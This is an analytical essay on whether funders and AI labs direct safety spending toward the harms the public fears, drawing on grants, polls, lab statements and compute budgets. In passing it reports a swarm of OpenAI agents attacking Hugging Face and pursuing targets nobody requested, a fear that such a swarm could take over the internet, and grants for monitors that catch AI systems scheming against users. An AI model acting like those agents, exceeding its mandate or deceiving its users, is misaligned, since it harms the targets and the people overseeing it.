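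Open Philanthropy's closest advisers came from a small circle. When it made the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky had already listed an "echo chamber" as one of the risks of choosing this cause. The advisers may well have been right, but their views didn't represent those of experts in general. In the 2025 survey, 272 experts gave disinformation about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as dangerous AI capabilities, but donors fund the two very unequally.

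Coefficient says it has grown recently mainly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and because it wants organisations to be ready for money from new donors who may soon enter the field. Neither reason involves public opinion. Berger writes that he was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI but changed his mind as the technology kept improving faster than he expected.

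The funders' explanations fit the dates, since a donor following public opinion would have had little reason to choose this cause in 2015. Funders can still leave out a motive, and an organisation that prides itself on independent judgement would find it unflattering to admit that it responded to public pressure.

The claim that safety research is neglected has become harder to defend as funding has grown. In 2015, a $1 million grant would have increased the combined budgets of the two institutes that Coefficient examined by half. In 2026, it adds about 0.05% to the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table. Coefficient could reply that $1.85 billion is still small next to what companies spend on building AI, and that researchers need more expensive computing than they did. Even so, a funder that prioritizes neglected problems should keep checking whether research on, say, AI fraud is now a better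 use of its next $1 million.

### Signs of public influence at the margin

The OpenAI Foundation is the most likely case of a large funder responding to popular concerns. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its mission, according to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Manifund reports that the foundation's resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation is also developing a separate programme on the economy. Many Americans want the government to act on both children and jobs.

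The foundation justifies its economic programme by "the scale of the economic transition", not by voters' worries. Its interest in young people may be more a response to political pressure. OpenAI has faced such pressure over children and chatbots, including the rival ballot measure from Common Sense Media, and the foundation has good reason to take it seriously because its wealth depends on the company. If this pressure did shape the foundation's agenda, the public influenced it through parents, legislators and campaigners rather than through polls. The effect on research is hard to judge until the foundation publishes its grants.

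The Future of Life Institute seems to have changed its public messaging more than its research funding. In September 2026 its media programme began to favour material on the AI industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. The focus on replacement sounds like a response to the finding that messages about jobs persuade people better than messages about extinction, though an organisation can talk about jobs to win support for rules against catastrophe. The institute's eight research and other grants for 2025 totalled $7.08 million, and the largest, $2.3 million, went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

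SFF divided its 2026 round into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track recommended $31.2 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million, and the Fairness Track recommended $8 million, or 13% of the round. A track's name is weak evidence of what its grants fund, so the Fairness Track's grants may not be for research on biased algorithms. Most of SFF's money goes to reducing existential risk, and work against a permanent AI dictatorship could easily count as a defence of freedom or fairness. The Freedom Track probably exceeded SFF's expectation because of the preferences of the part-time recommenders who choose the projects and Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor.

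Humanity AI's founders come closest to giving public worry as a reason. They describe workers who wonder whether AI will replace them and artists who fear for their intellectual property, and they want people to have "a powerful voice". But they don't cite a ranking of harms, and their five funding areas match what the foundations already supported. Mellon and the Doris Duke Foundation have long supported the arts, and Lumina supports education. One of the five areas is devoted to culture, but none is devoted to hacking or misinformation, which rank near the top of several polls. The foundations may have decided to act on AI because the public was worried, then chosen the areas to fund based on their existing missions.

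Two funders in Manifund's table support work on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could suffer or have interests. Macroscopic funds such work, and Longview has run a private fund for "digital minds". The public ranks this cause even lower than extinction; the possible suffering of AI systems came last in the Clearer Thinking study. Donors' own moral convictions explain these grants almost entirely.

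### Should donors follow the public?

John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argues that the stakes are too high to leave decisions about AI to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". His complaint also applies to a handful of donors. Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in Manifund's 2025 total, and a typical Coefficient grant needs active approval from only two people, the investigator and one other. Twelve recommenders, two of them anonymous, advised SFF's 2026 round. Voters can't remove any of these people, or Palfrey and the boards of the other Humanity AI foundations, even if those foundations choose causes that more voters care about.

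The political theorist Rob Reich adds an argument about taxes in *Just Giving* (2018). In the United States, donors can usually deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $100 million gift costs the donor $65 million and the government $35 million in lost revenue. Taxpayers who would prefer research on jobs therefore help pay for research on rogue AI. But they also help pay for other people's churches and opera houses, and few of them think a poll should decide which of these get donations.

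In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger says philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but won't win half the vote and have no obvious market. His examples include global health and farm animals. People in poor countries and animals can't vote in American elections, and neither can future generations, who would lose the most from extinction. Foundations that copied voters' priorities would mostly duplicate what elected governments already have reason to do.

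Reich accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks foundations can justify their privileges through "discovery", by paying for risky, long-term experiments that politicians and companies avoid. The public can then decide whether to adopt what works. AI safety fits this fairly well, since donors paid to train researchers whom government institutes could later hire. Coefficient first funded what became MATS, an AI safety training programme, with $250,000 in 2019, when a few students ran it as a side project. It now trains around 100 people per cohort.

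Foundations would also find it hard to follow public opinion. Electricity costs, hacking, job loss, misinformation and privacy have each come first in at least one recent American poll, so a foundation's priority would depend on which poll it used. Polls about worry don't show where money would help most, either. People may fear job loss above all and still think another study of it would be useless.

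But Berger's argument fits AI less well than it fits farm animals. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, so research on that subject isn't unpopular, though it may be a low priority for voters. The better defence of Coefficient's grants is that governments have been slow to pay for something most people would approve of, and that defence gets weaker if governments start paying for it.

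Funding policy work needs a stronger democratic justification than funding laboratory research, because a campaign for a law affects people who never agreed with the donor. A legislature still has to pass any law that results. A grant to study how a model reasons imposes nothing on anyone, and the worst outcome is usually a wasted grant. Tallinn's policy priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and off-switches, and Coefficient has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably do more harm than good, and he worried that donors' publicity might bring regulation on too early.

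When Smith asked why Coefficient didn't spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger answered that the cause was less neglected than others. That reasoning is consistent, but it means that many people's most urgent concern can get less money because others share it. Humanity AI, which made democracy one of its five areas, starts from nearly the opposite principle. A mixture of the two kinds of funder is probably healthier than either alone, though the mixture in 2026 is very lopsided.

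It may soon become more so. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith expects much of it to pass through Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation. The people deciding which AI harms deserve research would then owe their fortunes to AI companies. Coefficient by default donates its own shares in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds, but this doesn't cover shares its new donors would still own.

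## Company records: what AI labs say and what they fund

AI companies pay for much of the research on AI's dangers, and they warn about those dangers more openly than most industries warn about their own products. Their statements are dated, so readers can check whether the warnings changed after polls, lawsuits, elections or new models. But nobody seems to have published a count of how often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention each harm, so this history has to rely on individual statements. A different selection might make the changes look larger or smaller.

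### From extinction to jobs

In February 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that some people considered the risks of highly capable AI fictitious, but that it would operate "as if these risks are existential". In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most powerful models. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old blog post in which Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal said was his own worst fear. Altman discussed jobs in his reply.

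Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. In July Amodei testified to senators that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and that threats to humanity as a whole were further off.

Polls are unlikely to have caused these warnings. YouGov first asked Americans about extinction from AI in April 2023, two months after OpenAI's post. The timing fits new capabilities better, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

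By May 2025 Altman had changed his position on regulation, telling another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. Public opinion may have played some part, since fear of extinction had fallen in YouGov's polls in the meantime. The 2024 election is a simpler explanation, because the new administration wanted fewer rules and faster progress in the race with China, and Republicans now ran the committee.

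That same month, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most of the rise in the share of Americans expecting AI to cut jobs came after this interview, so he wasn't responding to that rise and may have contributed to it. About a week later, Hassabis told CNN that job losses worried him less than the misuse of AI. Both men had access to the same polls, which suggests their own views influenced their statements more than the polls did.

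Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", covered more topics. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies were more valuable than its warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the remedies included laws to protect civil liberties and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Many people who fear authoritarian control would support both. But Amodei also argued for keeping AI technology from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

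### What the chatbot lawsuits changed

OpenAI's measures on teenagers have a much clearer cause. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI published a post the same day about how ChatGPT handles people in distress. The company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said recent tragedies had led it to publish sooner than planned.

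A week later OpenAI promised parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. In between, on the day Adam's father and Megan Garcia testified to senators, Altman wrote that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. The company had probably begun some of this work earlier, since few firms build such a system in a month. But the order of events and OpenAI's own explanation both suggest that the deaths and the legal pressure prompted the changes.

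Adam's parents could sue OpenAI whether or not most Americans ranked harm to children first, and the company had to respond because a jury might award damages. The parents also wanted a safer product, so their success is better evidence that the public can influence what companies sell than what they research.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12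 months.

Neither reason involves public opinion, though Amodei also wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. If that is his real reason, the models' new capabilities changed his mind. Amodei would have learned about the Hugging Face attack without a poll, although it alarmed the public too.

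Other company leaders quickly joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that his company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). But some industry insiders said that the race between companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

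On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the post came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. The midterms could therefore explain when Amodei proposed a law, but not why he wanted a slowdown, because he had called for one two months before the vote.

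It is harder to tell how much the company has slowed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in early November that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Much of that acceleration probably came before Amodei's first post, so it doesn't show that he ignored his own advice.

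Amodei described a six-week delay in pretraining as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on that post pointed to another sacrifice, the transfer of a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's post but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an international deal. Amodei considers such a pause infeasible and undesirable.

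### What Anthropic did with its survey

Anthropic offers the clearest link between public opinion and a company's policies. It commissioned the survey of almost 52,000 Americans in which job loss was the most common fear. When Anthropic published the results on 12 June 2026, it described two policy frameworks it had recently announced as "relevant to these findings". One proposes mandatory independent testing of the most capable models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. The other sets out how governments could limit job losses and support workers.

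The dates allow for some influence. YouGov finished the interviews on 11 December 2025, so Anthropic's staff could have seen the results months before they wrote the frameworks. But "relevant" is a weak word, and Anthropic did not claim that the survey caused or changed anything.

The frameworks also fit the company's earlier positions. Amodei had warned about jobs five months before the survey began, and about biological weapons in 2023. Neither framework, as Anthropic summarised it, covers privacy or child safety, the two areas where respondents most wanted government to act. Testing the most capable models better matches fears about rogue AI, which ranked low.

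The survey might still have affected how much effort Anthropic put into the issue of jobs, or how it presented a policy it already favoured. A draft of the framework from before December 2025 would settle much of this if later versions differed in ways that matched the survey answers. The published connection concerns policy proposals, and the company did not announce that it was moving research money towards the harms people feared most.

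Anthropic also asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and respondents could choose three answers. Legal liability for AI companies came first with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slower development (27%). The November post fits these answers fairly well. Amodei wrote that AI rules should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Many respondents probably wanted more than this, since it adds no new liability.

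### Is extinction talk good for business?

Many critics think that AI companies warn about extinction because it helps them. A law professor made this argument in Flux soon after the 2023 extinction statement. He wrote that dealing with bias, surveillance, job losses and energy use would cost the companies a great deal, whereas they can respond to a distant threat with little more than workshops, white papers and donations to sympathetic laboratories. On this view, the warnings also advertise the product. If AI could end the world, businesses may worry about being left behind if they don't buy it, and governments may decide not to regulate it for fear that China will catch up.

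The professor thought most of the signatories were sincerely worried. His argument is about who gains when the public fixates on extinction, so it can hold even if the warnings are honest. But it depends on the claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weaken that claim for individual readers, but not for legislators or budgets.

OpenAI's conduct in 2023 gave some support to the critics' claim that AI companies ask for rules on future superintelligence while resisting rules on their current products. Days after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's rules, though he soon withdrew the remark. That June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have applied to its own models.

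The usual reply is that the warnings came before the products, so they could not have been attempts to sell a chatbot. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, named AI as the greatest risk of the century in a 2011 interview. Altman wrote his blog post in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic.

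But a company without a product still needs money and staff. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 out of concern about catastrophic risk, so fear of AI was already helping the company raise money. The early dates of the warnings are good evidence that the founders believed them, but weaker evidence that the warnings brought no advantage.

Another reply is that the warnings now hurt the companies that make them. Campaigners can use them to argue for strict limits on AI, and lawyers can quote them in court. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit cited company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Amodei also complains that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company uses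 regulation to protect itself from competitors.

If talk of extinction attracted money, as the marketing theory holds, one would expect plenty of it in Anthropic's prospectus, a document meant to sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) opens with the company's commitment to safety and its duty to balance shareholders' interests against its public purpose. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Apparently the company didn't expect talk of extinction to appeal to investors.

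That counts against the advertising theory more than the theory that the warnings deflect regulation, because the prospectus was for investors rather than legislators. Mowshowitz also reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can improve itself. Six weeks before the prospectus, Amodei had given AI self-improvement as his first reason to slow down. The two statements are compatible if every company slows down together, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would only slow down if the rest of the industry did too. The six-week delay that the company announced a month later was a modest exception.

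The rules a company supports are more useful to examine than how frightening its warnings are. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to escape regulation. The accusation of regulatory capture is also weaker when a law exempts small firms, as California's SB 53 largely does. On the other hand, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could raise standards faster than Congress would, but it could also give legislators an excuse not to act.

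Commentators who fear extinction can be more willing than the companies to give up other protections. Mowshowitz opposes letting Congress override state laws on the most advanced models, but sees room for it to override those on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. If Congress kept the first group of laws in exchange for overriding the second, concern about existential risk would have taken political effort away from near-term harms. He didn't propose such a trade, though, and one commentator's opinion is only weak evidence of how negotiations might go.

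If AI companies hoped their warnings would make them look responsible, they have had little success. In an Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. The warnings may still advertise AI's power, because people can believe a product is extremely powerful and distrust the company selling it. The survey has no earlier figure for comparison, so the warnings may have raised trust, lowered it or made no difference.

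### What the companies spend

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team broke up in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%.

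Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, its share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to what OpenAI had in 2023. Its spending on computing has roughly tripled each year, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If OpenAI had reserved the full fifth from the start and computing power had grown at that rate, then after three years the team would have had

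20% ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.7%

of the company's total. The true figure would be lower still, since a dollar buys more computing power each year.

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes. AI-led research and development took about 12%. These categories may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research.

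A rough conversion into dollars is possible. You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. The share that went to research rather than to serving customers isn't clear. If it was half, safety work would have used

$40 billion × 0.5 × 6% = $1.2 billion

a year, and if it was a quarter, $600 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $566 million in Manifund's table of philanthropic giving for 2025, and it leaves out salaries. But it depends on one week in July and on a quarter when spending was unusually high, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

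Money for researchers outside the companies is tiny by comparison. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in October 2023 it launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Part of that came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. In 2023 Anthropic alone spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, so the whole fund was worth about

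$10 million ÷ ($433 million ÷ 365) ≈ 8 days

of one founder's spending. At the rate of late 2026 it would cover little more than two hours.

The fund's second group of grants gave more than $5 million in total to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists work on hacking by AI agents, detecting potentially dangerous engineered proteins, and monitors that catch AI systems scheming against their users. Deepfakes topped YouGov's list of harms, and the fund had asked for proposals on synthetic content, which includes deepfakes, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. The proposals on that subject may have been weak, but the fund's choices resemble the experts' ranking much more than the public's.

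The AI Safety Fund appears to be winding down. Manifund found no grantees or news from 2026, and the forum says it will use the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems. Public concern is rising as the fund shrinks, so the fund offers little evidence that companies are responding to the polls. Companies still pay for outside research in other ways. OpenAI contributed to Britain's Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on how groups of AI agents can interact safely, though they had named no winners by 1 November.

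### What the companies keep private

None of the three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seems to publish an annual safety budget in dollars, broken down by harm. Anthropic's 6% covers all its safety work, without separating scam prevention from preventing an AI takeover. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published an equivalent figure. Company spending on removing abusive images or protecting teenagers is also hard to find, and companies may count that work as running a product rather than as research.

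Published papers are a poor substitute for data on safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of the labs' public research, but a commenter objected that companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of unrelated science, which makes its safety share look smaller. Two companies that spend the same on safety could therefore have different shares because one is more secretive.

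Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but they can't always publish what they see. In September Anthropic said that companies should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Seven weeks later it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

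Anthropic's reason was that the information might help other developers move faster, a fair concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down. The same reason would not justify hiding how a safety budget is divided among fraud, child protection, biological weapons and loss of control, because competitors would learn very little from those four numbers about building a better model.

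## Theory and publication data: is there a trade-off between the two kinds of harm?

AI companies don't publish how they divide their safety budgets, so nobody can check directly whether research on rogue AI takes money from research on fraud. People have argued about this trade-off since 2023, and a few researchers have looked for signs of it in web searches, grants and published papers.

### The distraction argument at its strongest

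In the magazine Noema in 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers gave the clearest account of how the distraction might work. They wrote that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. They worried that AI would draw attention away from other dangers, such as climate change and nuclear war, but one harm of AI could draw attention away from another in the same way.

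Extinction has some advantages in the competition with other AI harms, because it is dramatic and famous executives talk about it. Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that corporate laboratories use unscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also called the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless. Nature's editors wrote that doomsday talk encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

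Meanwhile, people already being harmed, who tend to belong to marginalised groups, have to wait. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this part of the argument as "deferred justice", in which fairness comes only after someone has dealt with speculative future risks.

Someone can accept all this and still think that AI might cause extinction one day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the executives who signed the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This point was strong in May 2023, but it is weaker now that Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to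 12 months.

Critics still make the distraction argument, as in the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

The argument for a trade-off combines claims about attention, money and working time, which need different evidence. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists make the claim about public attention and blame technology leaders and the reporters who quote them for the distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against that claim, at least for individual readers over a few minutes.

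In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks because resources are limited. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also wanted people to concentrate on today's problems, which they said experts had been warning about for years.

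One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the public could keep worrying about biased software even if legislators held hearings only on superintelligence.

### When money for one harm comes out of another's

Suppose funders spend 100 on research into AI's harms, of which 60 goes to near-term harms. Attention to existential risk then cuts the near-term share to 30%. If the budget is fixed, near-term research loses half its money and receives 30. If the same attention also raises the budget to 300, near-term research receives

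300 × 30% = 90

which is half as much again as before. The two causes are substitutes with the fixed budget and complements with the growing one, although the near-term share is the same in both. For near-term research to break even, the budget would have to reach

60 ÷ 30% = 200

so it would have to double.

Funding for near-term research could rise from 60 to 90 and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. ChatGPT's success alone might have doubled the budget without changing the near-term share, which would have given near-term research 120.

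| Situation | Total budget | Near-term share | Near-term research receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Extinction gets attention and the budget is fixed | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Extinction gets attention and the budget triples | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Extinction gets no attention and the budget doubles anyway | 200 | 60% | 120 |

Britain's AI Security Institute is close to the fixed case. It expects £60 million a year for four years, so its teams on criminal misuse and loss of control compete for the same money unless ministers add more. Philanthropy is closer to the growing case. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown several-fold since 2024, and ten other foundations have promised $500 million for work mostly on near-term harms. Near-term work may well have received a smaller share of philanthropic money even as the amount it received rose, but nobody has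 added up the near-term grants, so the table can't be filled in with real figures.

Whether there is a trade-off also depends on what donors would have funded instead. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never heard of existential risk, they would probably not have spent the money on research into biased hiring software. Coefficient also funds work on global health and farm animal welfare, so its interest in AI may have taken more money from those causes than from AI ethics research.

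Working time is harder to expand than money. A senator can hire more staff but can't attend three times as many hearings, and a newspaper has only one front page. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for lawmakers' time than for philanthropic money, though California's legislature found time for a chatbot bill and a catastrophic-risk bill in the same week.

### Replies to the argument

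Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as formal premises and found them largely unsupported. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms.

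Swoboda and colleagues answer each point. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries have also dominated policy debates, and those in tobacco and energy did so while playing down the risks. Companies also react to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in February 2024 when it took Gemini's image generator offline over biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes in the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

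The reply about Newsom addresses only which bills became law. Legislators, lobbyists and reporters also spent months on SB 1047, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. A critic could also drop the claims about all four effects and still argue, as Richards and his colleagues do, that attention is finite.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may expect that work to achieve nothing. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.

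*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replies to an editorial in *Nature* whose conclusion contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". The contrast holds only if extinction is not an actual risk, which is the point in dispute. If AI had no chance of causing extinction, any attention to the subject would be wasted, even if it took nothing from other causes, but few people would call it a distraction if the chance were 10%.

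### A search for signs of distraction

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from a study posted in late 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers consider existential risk one of the world's most important problems. The study's author works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to that side of the debate. The author looked for signs of distraction in policy, Google searches, AI ethics advocates' Twitter follower counts, and grants. The author also considered a comparison with environmentalism.

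The policy evidence was mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The author counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international summit would naturally concentrate on global dangers. The organisers had said existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation.

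Using the search data, the author estimated how interest in 14 topics changed when interest in existential risk rose, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten showed no clear effect. The table shows the other four in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in a topic typically varies.

| Search topic | Effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Overall change after spring 2023 |
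|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

The author named copyright as the only possible case of distraction, but the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. Perhaps reporters who covered extinction risk also quoted critics of the idea, which made Bender better known without sending many readers to her subject. Searches for AI ethics and copyright still rose substantially overall, so any distraction was smaller than whatever increased them. The estimates assume that no hidden factor affected both existential risk and the other topics. The author admits this assumption is false and calls the evidence weak.

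Advocates for work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast after extinction became news as before. Their organisations also continued to receive grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so its annual support rose from

$570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000

to

$1,330,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $443,000

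a year. But the study covers only three organisations and two foundations. It also lists no renewal of the MacArthur Foundation's two-year, $1 million grant from 2021 to the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded.

The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and concern about climate change may have drawn attention away from it. But rich countries mostly got their air pollution under control before they started to worry about the climate.

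The study is three years old. It came out before most of the growth in funding for research on catastrophic risk, and before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It is decent evidence that ethics groups did not suddenly collapse in 2023, but a slow decline would not have shown up by then.

The author came to think the question was unimportant, because two sides that agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about. That is mostly right, but people who agree on the size of the risks can still disagree about whether more research would reduce them.

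### The case for complements

The two causes could help each other. Alarm about one harm may make people warier of AI in general, and a rule on testing or liability can cover many harms. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats.

The best testimony for this view comes from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI. His opinion carries more weight than the forum study's because he used to argue the opposite. In 2025 he said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought the evidence had not borne out the worry about distracting individuals or the worry about distracting the advocacy groups that influence policy. He wrote that since Biden's order, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other, though they were generally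 unwilling to work together.

American research funding since 2025 is a problem for the complements view. The Trump administration cancelled fairness grants while it supported research on controlling AI, so official interest in one field did not protect the other. Some people who fear extinction also make the distraction argument in reverse, complaining that campaigns about bias made "safety" a partisan word and left politicians less willing to listen to warnings about an AI takeover.

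### Two fields that rarely publish together

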